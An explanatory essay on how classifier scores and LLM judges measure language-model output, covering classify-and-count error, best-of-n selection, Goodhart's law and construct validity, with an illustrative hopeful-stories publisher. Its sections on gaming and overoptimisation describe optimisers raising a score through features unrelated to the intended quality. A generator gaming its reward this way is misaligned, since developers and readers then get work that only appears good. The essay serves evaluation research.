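# Classifier scores as measures of LLM-generated text: validity, gaming and human checks

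## What a classifier score measures and how it becomes a target

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or a number, such as a quality rating of 7 out of 10. Researchers and companies run classifiers over the output of language models because human readers are slow and expensive. The score can serve as a measurement, as when a company reports that 4% of its model's replies are toxic, or as a target, as when a search or training process keeps whatever scores highest. A good measurement may still be a poor target, and much of the dispute over classifier scores is about how large this difference is.

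A hypothetical publisher asks a language model (the generator) for hopeful short stories, and a classifier gives each story a hopefulness score between 0 and 1. Hopefulness is the concept, the property the publisher cares about, and the score is a number meant to track it. All figures about this publisher are illustrative.

### From labels to a score

Building a classifier usually starts with people labelling text. In *PolyHope*, Balouchzahi, Sidorov and Gelbukh (2022) had annotators label tweets for hope, defined as an expectation, desire or wish about the future. They tried out eight candidate annotators on 200 sample tweets and kept three after interviews and a second trial. The three labelled 8,256 tweets, 4,175 of them as hope. Their agreement, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa), was 0.85, which is high for a concept so hard to define. The team then fine-tuned six pretrained language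 models on the labels, adjusting the models' weights until the outputs matched the annotators' decisions. On tweets outside the training data, the best model had an F1 score of 0.85, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

A classifier of this kind can learn only what its labels contain. Balouchzahi and colleagues complain that annotators of the two earlier hope collections, both made of YouTube comments, marked general positivity and support, so a model trained on them detects nice comments. Their own definition counts any wish as hope, and their examples include a tweet whose writer wants somebody to choke on cold spaghetti. A classifier that reproduced these labels perfectly could still be wrong for a publisher picking hopeful stories.

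Most trained classifiers return a number, and a threshold turns it into a label. If the publisher labels every story that scores above 0.5 as hopeful and then raises the threshold to 0.8, it will mislabel fewer gloomy stories as hopeful but miss more hopeful ones.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict, and it needs no new labels. The prompt often includes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria to mark as met or not met. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), the judge receives a short story and a yes-or-no question about its quality or relevance, and the score is calculated from the log probabilities of the two answers. For poems, GPT-4 gave a rating from 1 to 10, and repeated ratings of the same poem varied by at most one point.

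Reward models, the classifiers used in much chatbot training, learn from comparisons between texts. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, so they had labellers pick the best of four texts and fitted a model to the picks. Such a model's scores can rank two stories, but the scale has no natural zero and no value that means a story is hopeful.

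### Three uses of one number

The publisher can use the score to report what share of the generator's stories are hopeful or to compare two generators. It can also use the score as a fitness score in a search process, which keeps or discards texts, prompts or model updates based on that number.

These uses tolerate different errors. A reported share is right only if the classifier's misses and false alarms cancel out, or if someone knows their rates and corrects for them. A comparison of two generators can be right despite large errors, provided they are about equal for both. A fitness score must rank texts correctly at the very top of the scale, including texts of kinds that did not exist when the classifier was tested.

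### Why counting flagged texts gives the wrong share

The commonest way to report a share is to run the classifier over a collection and count what it flags. The name for this is classify-and-count, and its error has a simple form. Three quantities determine it:

- the true-positive rate (tpr), the share of texts with the property that the classifier flags;
- the false-positive rate (fpr), the share of texts without the property that it flags anyway;
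- the base rate p, the share of texts in the collection that really have the property.

Suppose the publisher has N stories. Then pN are hopeful, and the classifier flags tpr·pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are not hopeful, and it flags fpr·(1 − p)N of those. Add the two and divide by N:

observed rate = tpr·p + fpr·(1 − p)

With a tpr of 0.9, an fpr of 0.1 and a base rate of 0.3, the observed rate is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34, which is four percentage points too high. *Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and credits the formula to a 2008 analysis by Forman. The size and direction of the error depend on the base rate. With this tpr and fpr, the count is correct at a base rate of 0.5, too low above that and too high below it. At a base rate of 0.02, the classifier flags 11.6% of the stories, nearly six times the true share.

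Low base rates are common in practice. In *Hope Speech Detection* (2019), 2.45% of randomly sampled YouTube comments contained hope. Of the 28,451 English comments described in *IIITT@LT-EDI-EACL2021-Hope Speech Detection* (2021), 2,484 (8.7%) were hopeful, compared with about half of the PolyHope tweets. Definitions differ between these collections, and half of the raw PolyHope tweets came from searches for words like "hope" and "wish". A classifier with PolyHope's accuracy would label about 21% of a collection as hopeful when the true share was 8.7%, assuming that its errors split evenly between the classes and, generously, that it performs just as well on other text.

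A classifier can work for rare properties, but only if it wrongly flags very few texts. The *Hope Speech Detection* classifier flagged 111 comments in a new sample, and human checkers confirmed 94. If the base rate there was also 2.45%, the formula implies that the classifier wrongly flagged less than half a percent of the comments without hope.

Comparisons between generators go wrong when the classifier's error rates differ between them. Suppose both of the publisher's generators write hopeful stories 30% of the time, but one uses more cheerful words, which raises the classifier's false positive rate on its stories from 0.1 to 0.2. The classifier will then label 41% of that generator's stories hopeful, compared with 34% of the other's. In a similar real case, Saaro and colleagues had three language models write 10,000 short stories each with a requested sentiment, then ran several classifiers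 on all of them. Two human raters judged 100 stories per model and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Generator | Human raters (100 stories) | Small sentiment model | Llama-3.2-3B as judge | GPT-5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% |

Every classifier undercounts relative to the human raters, but the classifiers' disagreement about ranking is a bigger problem. On the same stories, GPT-5 scores the 70B model more than five points above Llama-2-7B, while the small sentiment model scores it almost three points below. With 10,000 stories per generator, gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one of the classifiers has the order wrong. The human ratings favour GPT-5's order, but with only 100 ratings per generator, a seven-point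 gap is not enough to confirm it.

### Three ways to optimise a score

Once the score decides what survives, some process is pushing it up. That process is the optimiser, and three kinds are in wide use.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to optimise for a classifier score. The generator writes n stories for one prompt, the classifier scores them, and the publisher keeps the top-scoring one. This selection uses only the n scores and determines which story people read, without changing the generator.

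Evolutionary search repeats the selection and uses the winners to generate new candidates. In the version that *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) describes, every member of a starting population gets a fitness score, and the top fifth become candidate parents, with higher scorers more likely to be drawn. The language model writes offspring from a prompt containing the parents, and only the N best of old and new stay in the pool. The scores therefore change the pool and the prompts, but not the generator's weights. Until recently, this required a fitness function that a computer could calculate, such as the running speed of a program. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) uses LLM judges instead, which it describes as a move from "computable metrics" to "describable qualities". *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* used an LLM judge to evolve stories about a spy and a politician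 for 2,000 iterations per run, sorting them into cells by genre and ending. A new story replaced the occupant of its cell only if the judge scored it higher.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator writes a text, the classifier's score serves as the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring texts more probable. Ziegler and colleagues did this with a sentiment classifier they had trained on Amazon reviews. A version of GPT-2 continued excerpts from books, and its reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was a positive review. They note that optimising this reward alone would produce incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty for drifting from the original model. Even with the penalty, human judges preferred a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the classifier-trained one, 77% to 23%. This may be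 partly because a cheerful passage in a novel differs from a positive product review, in which case the classifier was the wrong measure even before optimisation.

### How far the generator has moved

The standard measure of the drift that Ziegler and colleagues penalised is the KL divergence. It is the average, over texts drawn from the changed generator, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each text is under that generator than under the original. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

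For best-of-n one can work the value out without running anything. Give every possible story a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its score. A single draw lands anywhere on that range with equal probability, while the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a story at rank u. The average logarithm of that factor, taken over the selected stories, is

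KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers present as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs. However large n gets, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because selection can at most return the better output every time, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact for whole stories at ordinary values of n, because each story is extremely improbable.

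Gao and colleagues also advise against using KL to compare different optimisers. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and a generator can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the score.

A rising score also doesn't show that the drift went towards hope. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-n text beats a fresh single text, on the score used for selection, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Without ties, it wins exactly that often, because each of the n + 1 texts is equally likely to score highest. For n = 4 the win rate is 80%, and it would be 80% even if the classifier assigned every story an arbitrary number. If a publisher reports that the selected stories win 80% of the time on the classifier that selected them, that result shows only that the publisher picked the highest-scoring story from each set of four.

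This is why evaluators separate the training classifier, whose score the optimiser uses, from a held-out classifier kept only for evaluation. Held-out human evaluation goes further by having people rate the optimised texts, without using their ratings to train the classifier or steer the optimiser.

### Goodhart's law

The worry that a measure becomes unreliable under pressure is older than language models. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped estimate how the British public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971 and relying on interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, which included interest-bearing deposits. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) attributes much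 of this to the reform itself, which led banks to compete for deposits as they had not before.

Goodhart also noticed that similar relationships were failing in other countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the central bank's preferred indicator. *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 conference paper for the Reserve Bank of Australia, generalised this in what Goodhart calls a jocular footnote: once a government relies on a statistical regularity for control, the regularity will collapse. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

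British banks changed their behaviour because they had something to gain, but a story generator need not have any such motive. If some stories score high for reasons unrelated to hope, selecting for high scores will favour them. Theorists now distinguish four ways in which this kind of failure can happen. Gaming usually means that a score rises through features the classifier rewards, without a matching gain in the concept, and the term implies no intent. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* reports a probable instance in which the judge's scores mostly agreed with human ratings, but the correlation dropped for texts that scored between 0.995 and 1. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the score is still rising but the real quality has begun to fall.

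The publisher therefore needs to answer three questions before trusting the high-scoring stories. When is the score valid, meaning that evidence supports reading it as a measure of hopefulness? How could the publisher tell if the optimiser were gaming the score? What do human ratings add that another classifier would not, given that human raters also disagree with each other?

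## The case for relying on classifier scores

Evaluators who rely on classifiers argue that a few hundred human ratings are also unreliable, mainly because there are so few of them, and that developers can answer many of their questions with even a mediocre classifier. They rarely claim that the scores are free of error.

### What human ratings cost

Suppose the publisher has two generators that write hopeful stories 33% and 30% of the time (illustrative figures, as before). Human raters would need to read about 3,800 stories from each generator to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Saaro and colleagues had people label 100 per generator. Expert judgements are even harder to collect in large numbers. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 yes-or-no criteria each, so scoring 11 models once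 takes 825,000 verdicts.

Automatic scoring also allows experiments that would require too much grading for people to do. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, gave GPT-5 diagnostic cases a few words at a time and had an automatic grader mark its answer at each length, across thousands of responses. With 50 tokens of text or fewer, about 40 words, GPT-5 had the right diagnosis among its top ten guesses in 42% of the cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Optimisation also depends on automatic scoring, because people can't read every candidate quickly enough.

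Classifier scores are also repeatable. A new panel of raters brings new standards, whereas a classifier with fixed weights can score this year's texts and last year's in the same way. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, uses an open model as its judge partly for this reason. The team runs the model on its own hardware, so it can repeat the scoring for free. The commercial judges it considered charge for every call, and outsiders cannot reproduce their results.

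### How the practice took hold

Classifier scores first appeared alongside human ratings. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) steered GPT-2 without retraining it, using gradients from a small classifier to push the model's internal state towards a chosen topic or sentiment as it wrote. For the sentiment test, the researchers generated 45 passages meant to be very positive and 45 very negative, from openings such as "The potato". Human annotators compared passages in pairs and could answer "both" or "neither". A separate classifier, trained on IMDB film reviews, also checked the sentiment.

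| Method | Right sentiment, human annotators | Right sentiment, external classifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| GPT-2, best of several samples | 41.5% | 62.2% |
| GPT-2, steered | 39.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-2, steered, best of several samples | 73.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-2, weighted word choice | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| CTRL, a larger model trained with control codes | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| GPT-2 after reinforcement learning (positive only) | 13.3% | 77.8% |

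The classifier's figure is higher in every row, by 5 points for the full steering method and 33 for plain GPT-2. The paper comments only that the classifier results show roughly the same pattern, with smaller gaps between methods. Part of the discrepancy is probably because humans can answer "neither", while a classifier that must choose between positive and negative will get a neutral passage right about half the time by chance.

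A year later, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, relied on a classifier for nearly everything. They cut 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had language models continue the first half, 25 times per prompt, in up to 20 tokens. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. They reported two metrics:

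- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest of the 25 scores for a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

RealToxicityPrompts reports that GPT-2, when given non-toxic prompts, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a 0.48 probability of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The full test needs about 2.5 million continuations per model, and a person reading one every ten seconds would take roughly 7,000 hours. The reported probabilities also imply that at least 55,000 of GPT-2's continuations scored as toxic, and a classifier spares people from reading them.

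Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective API against their own judgement and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 passages written by GPT-2. Such errors matter more for these metrics than for a simple count, because one false alarm among 25 continuations is enough to mark a prompt as toxic. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 25 harmless continuations 40% of the time.

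Large developers adopted the method quickly. For *GLaM* (2021), Google used the same prompts and detector, citing earlier studies that had done so. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) still lists both metrics as common, but there are now more prompt sets and classifiers. One successor to the original prompt set has 425,000 prompts in 17 languages, and another covers 28 languages. Besides Perspective API, which is closing, researchers use classifiers fine-tuned on public comment data and, increasingly, language models prompted to detect toxicity.

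Researchers have measured other properties in a similar way. Saaro and colleagues describe classify-and-count as the prevailing method and cite a benchmark that picked classifiers with high download counts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta write in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that release decisions draw on estimates of how often a model violates policy, and that these estimates usually come from an LLM judge, a fine-tuned model or human annotators.

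### Why a wrong rate can still give the right order

Developers often care less about a model's exact rate than about whether the new version is better than the old one. For that question, the defenders of classifiers have a simple mathematical argument. Let the publisher's generators A and B write hopeful stories at true rates p_A and p_B, and suppose the classifier has the same tpr and fpr on both. The formula for the observed rate can be rearranged as

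observed rate = fpr + (tpr − fpr)·p

Subtract B's observed rate from A's, and the first term cancels:

observed difference = (tpr − fpr)·(p_A − p_B)

If the classifier flags hopeful stories more often than others, its true positive rate (tpr) is higher than its false positive rate (fpr), and the better generator scores higher on average. With a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.1, two generators that write hopeful stories 33% and 30% of the time would have observed rates of 36.4% and 34%. Both observed rates are off by more than the true difference of 3 points, but the order is right and the observed difference is 2.4 points, or 80% of the true one.

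A worse classifier shrinks the difference further, but the publisher can compensate by scoring more stories. Detecting this gap takes about 6,200 stories per generator with the classifier above, compared with 3,800 for error-free human raters. With a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3, it takes about 27,000, which is far too many for people to read, but a classifier can feasibly score them.

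Collot and colleagues use this argument to recommend choosing the judge with the highest tpr − fpr, known as Youden's J. This is equivalent to choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of positive and negative texts it labels correctly. In one of their examples, 8.3% of responses violate policy. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the rest, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher overall accuracy, but A preserves 61% of a true difference between models and B only 49%. A's practical advantage is smaller than these percentages imply, because its false alarms also add noise. At that base rate, detecting a small difference would take almost the same number of responses with either judge.

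The argument assumes that both error rates are the same for all the generators. This assumption matters more when the gap between them is small. In the publisher's case, a false-positive rate of 14% instead of 10% on the weaker generator's stories would reverse the order. If the true rates were 50% and 30%, the false-positive rate would have to rise to about 33% to do so. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a similar warning about near-ties and says that evaluators should justify using one set of error rates for several models.

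The figures from *Plug and Play Language Models* allow a rough check of whether the classifier made the same errors on every method's text. If it did, its figures would lie on a straight line when plotted against the human ones. A line through plain GPT-2 and the full steering method has a slope of 0.49 and predicts the classifier's figures for the other three ways of sampling from GPT-2 to within 2.3 points. It misses CTRL by 16 points and the reinforcement-learning model by 28. The samples are small, and the reinforcement-learning row covers only positive passages, so the misses may have several causes. Still, the pattern is consistent with classifier errors that stay similar across variants of one generator and change when the generator does.

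### How closely automatic evaluators match people

The order-preservation argument is useful only if classifiers track human judgement at least moderately well, and recent studies suggest that good ones do. The natural benchmark is how well people agree with each other.

Buckley and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence. They collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to clinical answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had several language models score the same answers using the published rubrics, and compared how closely these models' scores matched the physicians' scores with how closely the physicians' scores matched each other.

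| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of three frontier judges |
|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* Healer cases | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| *NEJM* case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The right-hand column overstates how well the judges perform, because it picks the best one for each task after the fact. On the landmark cases, GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians only about 30% of the time. The team therefore fine-tuned a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading, on cases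 held out from its training. Since it learned from physicians' scores in the same body of research, this shows that it can stand in for those panels, but a different panel might have scored the answers differently.

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case of a developer who has a new task and fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. A language model proposes criteria for the task, which LLM judges then apply. The system adds relevant metrics from a bank of 48 existing ones, then fits a regression to find the combination that best predicts the human feedback. By default it keeps five metrics.

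The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of text pairs that the score and the people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, tau was 0.382 for product descriptions and 0.145 for code completions, compared with 0.272 and 0.025 for an ordinary LLM judge. Ignoring ties, 0.382 means the score and the people agree on the order of 69% of pairs. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels. These comparisons are with other automatic methods and not with a second human rater, so they show an improvement but not how much further improvement is possible.

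AutoMetrics also worked as an optimisation target in one small test. Optimising an airline customer-service agent against it raised the share of test tasks the agent completed from 60% to 72%. Optimising for actual task success brought the share to 68%. The four-point gap between the two results is well within the margin of error.

In several smaller checks on model-written text, judges also agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, Cohen's kappa was 0.71 between the judge and human annotators and 0.76 between annotators. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), the judge agreed with people 89.9% of the time and people agreed with each other 91.6% of the time. The second comparison slightly favours the judge, because the researchers compared it with the combined human verdict,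 which is less erratic than any one person's.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether human labels deserve priority. They had 13 language models and three doctoral students apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement with one another was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the students and every model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. Crowd workers, whom researchers often hire as a cheap human standard, did clearly worse than the models. Because people wrote the texts, the result supports LLM judges as readers in general more than as evaluators of other models' output.

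### What defenders concede

Careful defenders accept that a raw count is not a true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting it, which in the simplest case means solving the earlier formula for p:

p = (observed rate − fpr)/(tpr − fpr)

An observed rate of 34% then becomes 30% again, provided someone has measured the two error rates on suitable text.

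Supporters of classifier scores accept that an LLM judge needs testing on each new task. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a judge can replace one member of a human panel without reducing the panel's agreement by more than a small margin. Judges passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset.

Scores for single texts are weaker evidence than averages over many texts. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), describes a study of 1,056 stories in which LLM and human ratings produced similar rankings of story-writing systems but correlated only moderately or weakly on individual stories. Even averages may not measure some qualities reliably. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between an LLM's and people's ratings of surprise in human-written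 stories.

In return, defenders can ask a critic who disputes a reported ranking to show that the classifier's error rates differ between the generators by enough to reverse it, not just that the classifier makes mistakes. A critic who prefers human ratings would also have to show that an affordable number of them would do better. With 100 ratings per generator, even raters who never made a mistake would put the publisher's 33% generator ahead of its 30% one only about two times in three. The classifier with a tpr of 0.9 and an fpr of 0.1, scoring 10,000 stories from each, would get the order right more than 99.9% of the time if its error rates were the same for both generators.

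## The case for demanding proof that the score measures the concept

If the publisher's classifier responds mostly to cheerfulness, scoring another 10,000 stories will only make the publisher more confident in a wrong answer. Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because nobody can observe a person's intelligence or anxiety directly to check a test against it. They came to demand evidence of what a score means, as well as evidence that it predicts something.

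### Construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) discussed tests that cannot be checked against an adequate outside standard. They called the attribute such a test is meant to measure a construct. For the publisher, the construct is hopefulness. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct.

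In one of their examples, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. This number needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival explanation is that it measures academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat when they fail. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the test also correlates with friends' ratings of tenseness, but not with social class or career aims.

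Cronbach and Meehl called a set of such expected relationships a nomological network. A small network for hopefulness might include the expectations that a hopeful story gives some character a better future to aim at, that its readers expect things to improve, and that it can still be sad. Cronbach and Meehl wanted investigators to spell out the network because people use the same word differently. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test fails and the second that it works. The publisher disagrees in this way with PolyHope's broad definition of hope.

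In this scheme, an instrument could eventually replace the human judgement first used to check it. People first accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly matched what felt hot. It replaced touch as the standard after it proved more consistent and physicists explained why it worked. A classifier could in principle come to deserve more trust than the people who labelled its training data, but agreement with those labels wouldn't be enough to show that it did.

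Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a table of correlations as a partial check on whether a score measures its concept. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure doesn't agree too closely with measures of other things. Both are necessary because a score reflects the method as well as the attribute. They reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with classmates' ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have been rating how much they liked each child. An LLM judge that scores a story for hope, warmth and quality could be doing something similar.

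Campbell and Fiske also placed reliability and validity on one continuum, where agreement between methods is evidence of reliability if the methods are very similar and of validity if they are very different. By that standard, agreement between two LLM judges using the same rubric is mostly evidence of reliability.

### Messick, Borsboom and the meaning of "valid"

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two main ways a score can fail. Construct underrepresentation means the test leaves out part of the concept, as when a hope classifier misses hope in a sad story. Construct-irrelevant variance means something outside the concept affects the score, such as the number of cheerful words.

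Messick included the consequences of testing in validity, and wrote that "validity judgments are value judgments". But an unwelcome outcome does not always make a score invalid. Suppose the publisher's classifier rejects most stories by religious writers. If it misses hope expressed through prayer, it is measuring hopefulness badly. But the score may be valid if the stories really are less hopeful, and the publisher then has to decide whether hopefulness should determine what it publishes.

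Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much narrower definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the score. Validity is then a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has established it. Their *Validity and Truth* compares the difference between validity and validation to that between truth and verification. Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. *Whose consensus is it anyway?*, a commentary on the debate, notes that "validity" can refer either to whether a test measures what it should or to how far an interpretation of its score is justified.

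The disagreement affects what evidence the publisher should collect. If hopeful stories tend to be cheerful, a pure sentiment classifier will correlate with human ratings of hope, with sales to readers who want hopeful stories, and with much else in the network. On the causal view, it would still not measure hope, because making a story more hopeful without changing its mood would not change the score. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score. This is much easier with a classifier than with people, because the publisher can edit a story and score it again, while an experimenter can't adjust a person's intelligence at will.

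The causal view also requires hopefulness to exist independently of the score. If a story's hopefulness depends partly on who reads it, the classifier can at best predict how some group of readers will respond. That may be enough for the publisher, but the publisher should then say which readers it means.

A change of use matters more directly on Messick's view. Evidence that justifies using a score to track a monthly average doesn't automatically justify using it to pick individual stories, so selection needs its own argument. Borsboom and colleagues would treat whether it is wise to use a score as a separate question from whether the score is valid. The publisher has reason to check again on either view, because the causes of high scores among the selected stories may differ from the causes in general.

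Taken literally, the 2004 definition is too easy to satisfy because it sets no minimum for how much the attribute must affect the score. A classifier that responds strongly to sentiment and slightly to hope would pass as a measure of hope. *Validity and Truth* describes a stricter reading from latent variable theory, in which the expected score rises with the attribute and depends on nothing else when the attribute is held fixed. No real classifier is likely to meet that standard fully, but it is the better one for a fitness score because an optimiser can exploit anything other than the attribute that raises the score.

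### How the theory reached machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought this framework to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They split construct validity into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises and applies to a measure of gender bias in search rankings. Four of them (content, convergent, discriminant and consequential validity) correspond to ideas already described. The other three are face validity (whether the measure looks plausible), predictive validity (whether it predicts related properties) and hypothesis validity (whether it supports what people already know about the concept). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses the same framework to examine LLM judges. It associates random errors with poor reliability and systematic errors with poor validity, so averaging many scores reduces only the random errors.

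In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that presented benchmarks for language models and produced a checklist for establishing construct validity. They selected the articles by screening 46,114 from 2018 to 2024, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation. Many of the benchmarks had contested or unclear definitions of what they measured, and 27% relied at least partly on convenience samples. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which shows careless statistics but not necessarily poor validity. The review covers benchmarks in general, not just classifiers. The unclear definitions are more worrying here, since nobody can check whether a score measures a concept that its designers never clearly defined.

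### Tests for the hopefulness classifier

The publisher should first measure how reliable the score is, because random error limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else. A trained classifier with fixed weights gives the same story the same score every time, so running it twice proves little. An LLM judge's score may vary between runs, and rewording the rubric or rearranging the paragraphs may change the score from either.

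A team checking content coverage would list the kinds of hope it cares about, such as recovery after a loss or persistence without reward, and make sure the test stories include enough of each. A classifier trained on tweets has learned from wishes a sentence or two long, so it may miss hope that develops over 2,000 words without appearing in any single sentence.

Convergence requires a second method that differs from the classifier as much as possible. The publisher could ask readers to write down what they expect the main character's life to be like a year after the story ends, then have someone else mark whether that life has improved, so that nobody has to rate hopefulness. The publisher should compare the results story by story, because agreement on averages can hide disagreement about individual texts. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of conversational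 systems in which two rankings of the systems could match perfectly while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric.

A known-groups test compares the scores of groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl's example is a scale of attitudes toward the Church, on which church members scored differently from people who did not attend. No difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale, but perfect separation would have been suspicious too, because some people go to church without liking it. The publisher could commission hopeful and bleak stories, but a sentiment classifier would probably separate them just as well. A harder test would compare sad stories that contain hope with contented ones in which nobody wants anything to change.

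### A hope score that is mostly sentiment

Telling hope from sentiment takes at least two concepts and two methods. Suppose an LLM judge and a panel of readers each rate 300 stories for hope and for sentiment, and the publisher also counts the words. Campbell and Fiske called the resulting table of correlations a multitrait-multimethod matrix. These figures are illustrative:

| | Hope, classifier | Sentiment, classifier | Hope, readers | Sentiment, readers |
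|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, classifier | 0.85 | | | |
| Hope, readers | 0.45 | 0.40 | | |
| Sentiment, readers | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.50 | |
| Word count | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table:

1. Two methods of measuring the same concept should agree substantially. The classifier's hope score correlates 0.45 with the readers' hope ratings, which is enough to justify looking further.
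2. That correlation should be higher than those between different concepts measured by different methods. Here it is lower, because the hope score correlates 0.70 with the readers' sentiment ratings.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts measured by the same method. The classifier's two scores correlate 0.85 with each other, so the hope score fails here too.
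4. The concepts should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. Checking this properly takes at least three concepts, but it is a bad sign that hope and sentiment correlate 0.85 for the classifier and only 0.50 for the readers.

If the publisher reported only the 0.45, the classifier would look moderately good. The rest of the table shows that this agreement comes almost entirely from sentiment. The readers' sentiment ratings explain 49% of the variance in the hope score (0.70 squared). Adding their hope ratings to the prediction brings this to only 50%. In terms of partial correlation, which measures the association left over after allowing for a third variable, the agreement between the classifier and the readers about hope falls from 0.45 to

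(0.45 − 0.70 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.16

Among stories that readers find equally cheerful, the score says little about which are more hopeful.

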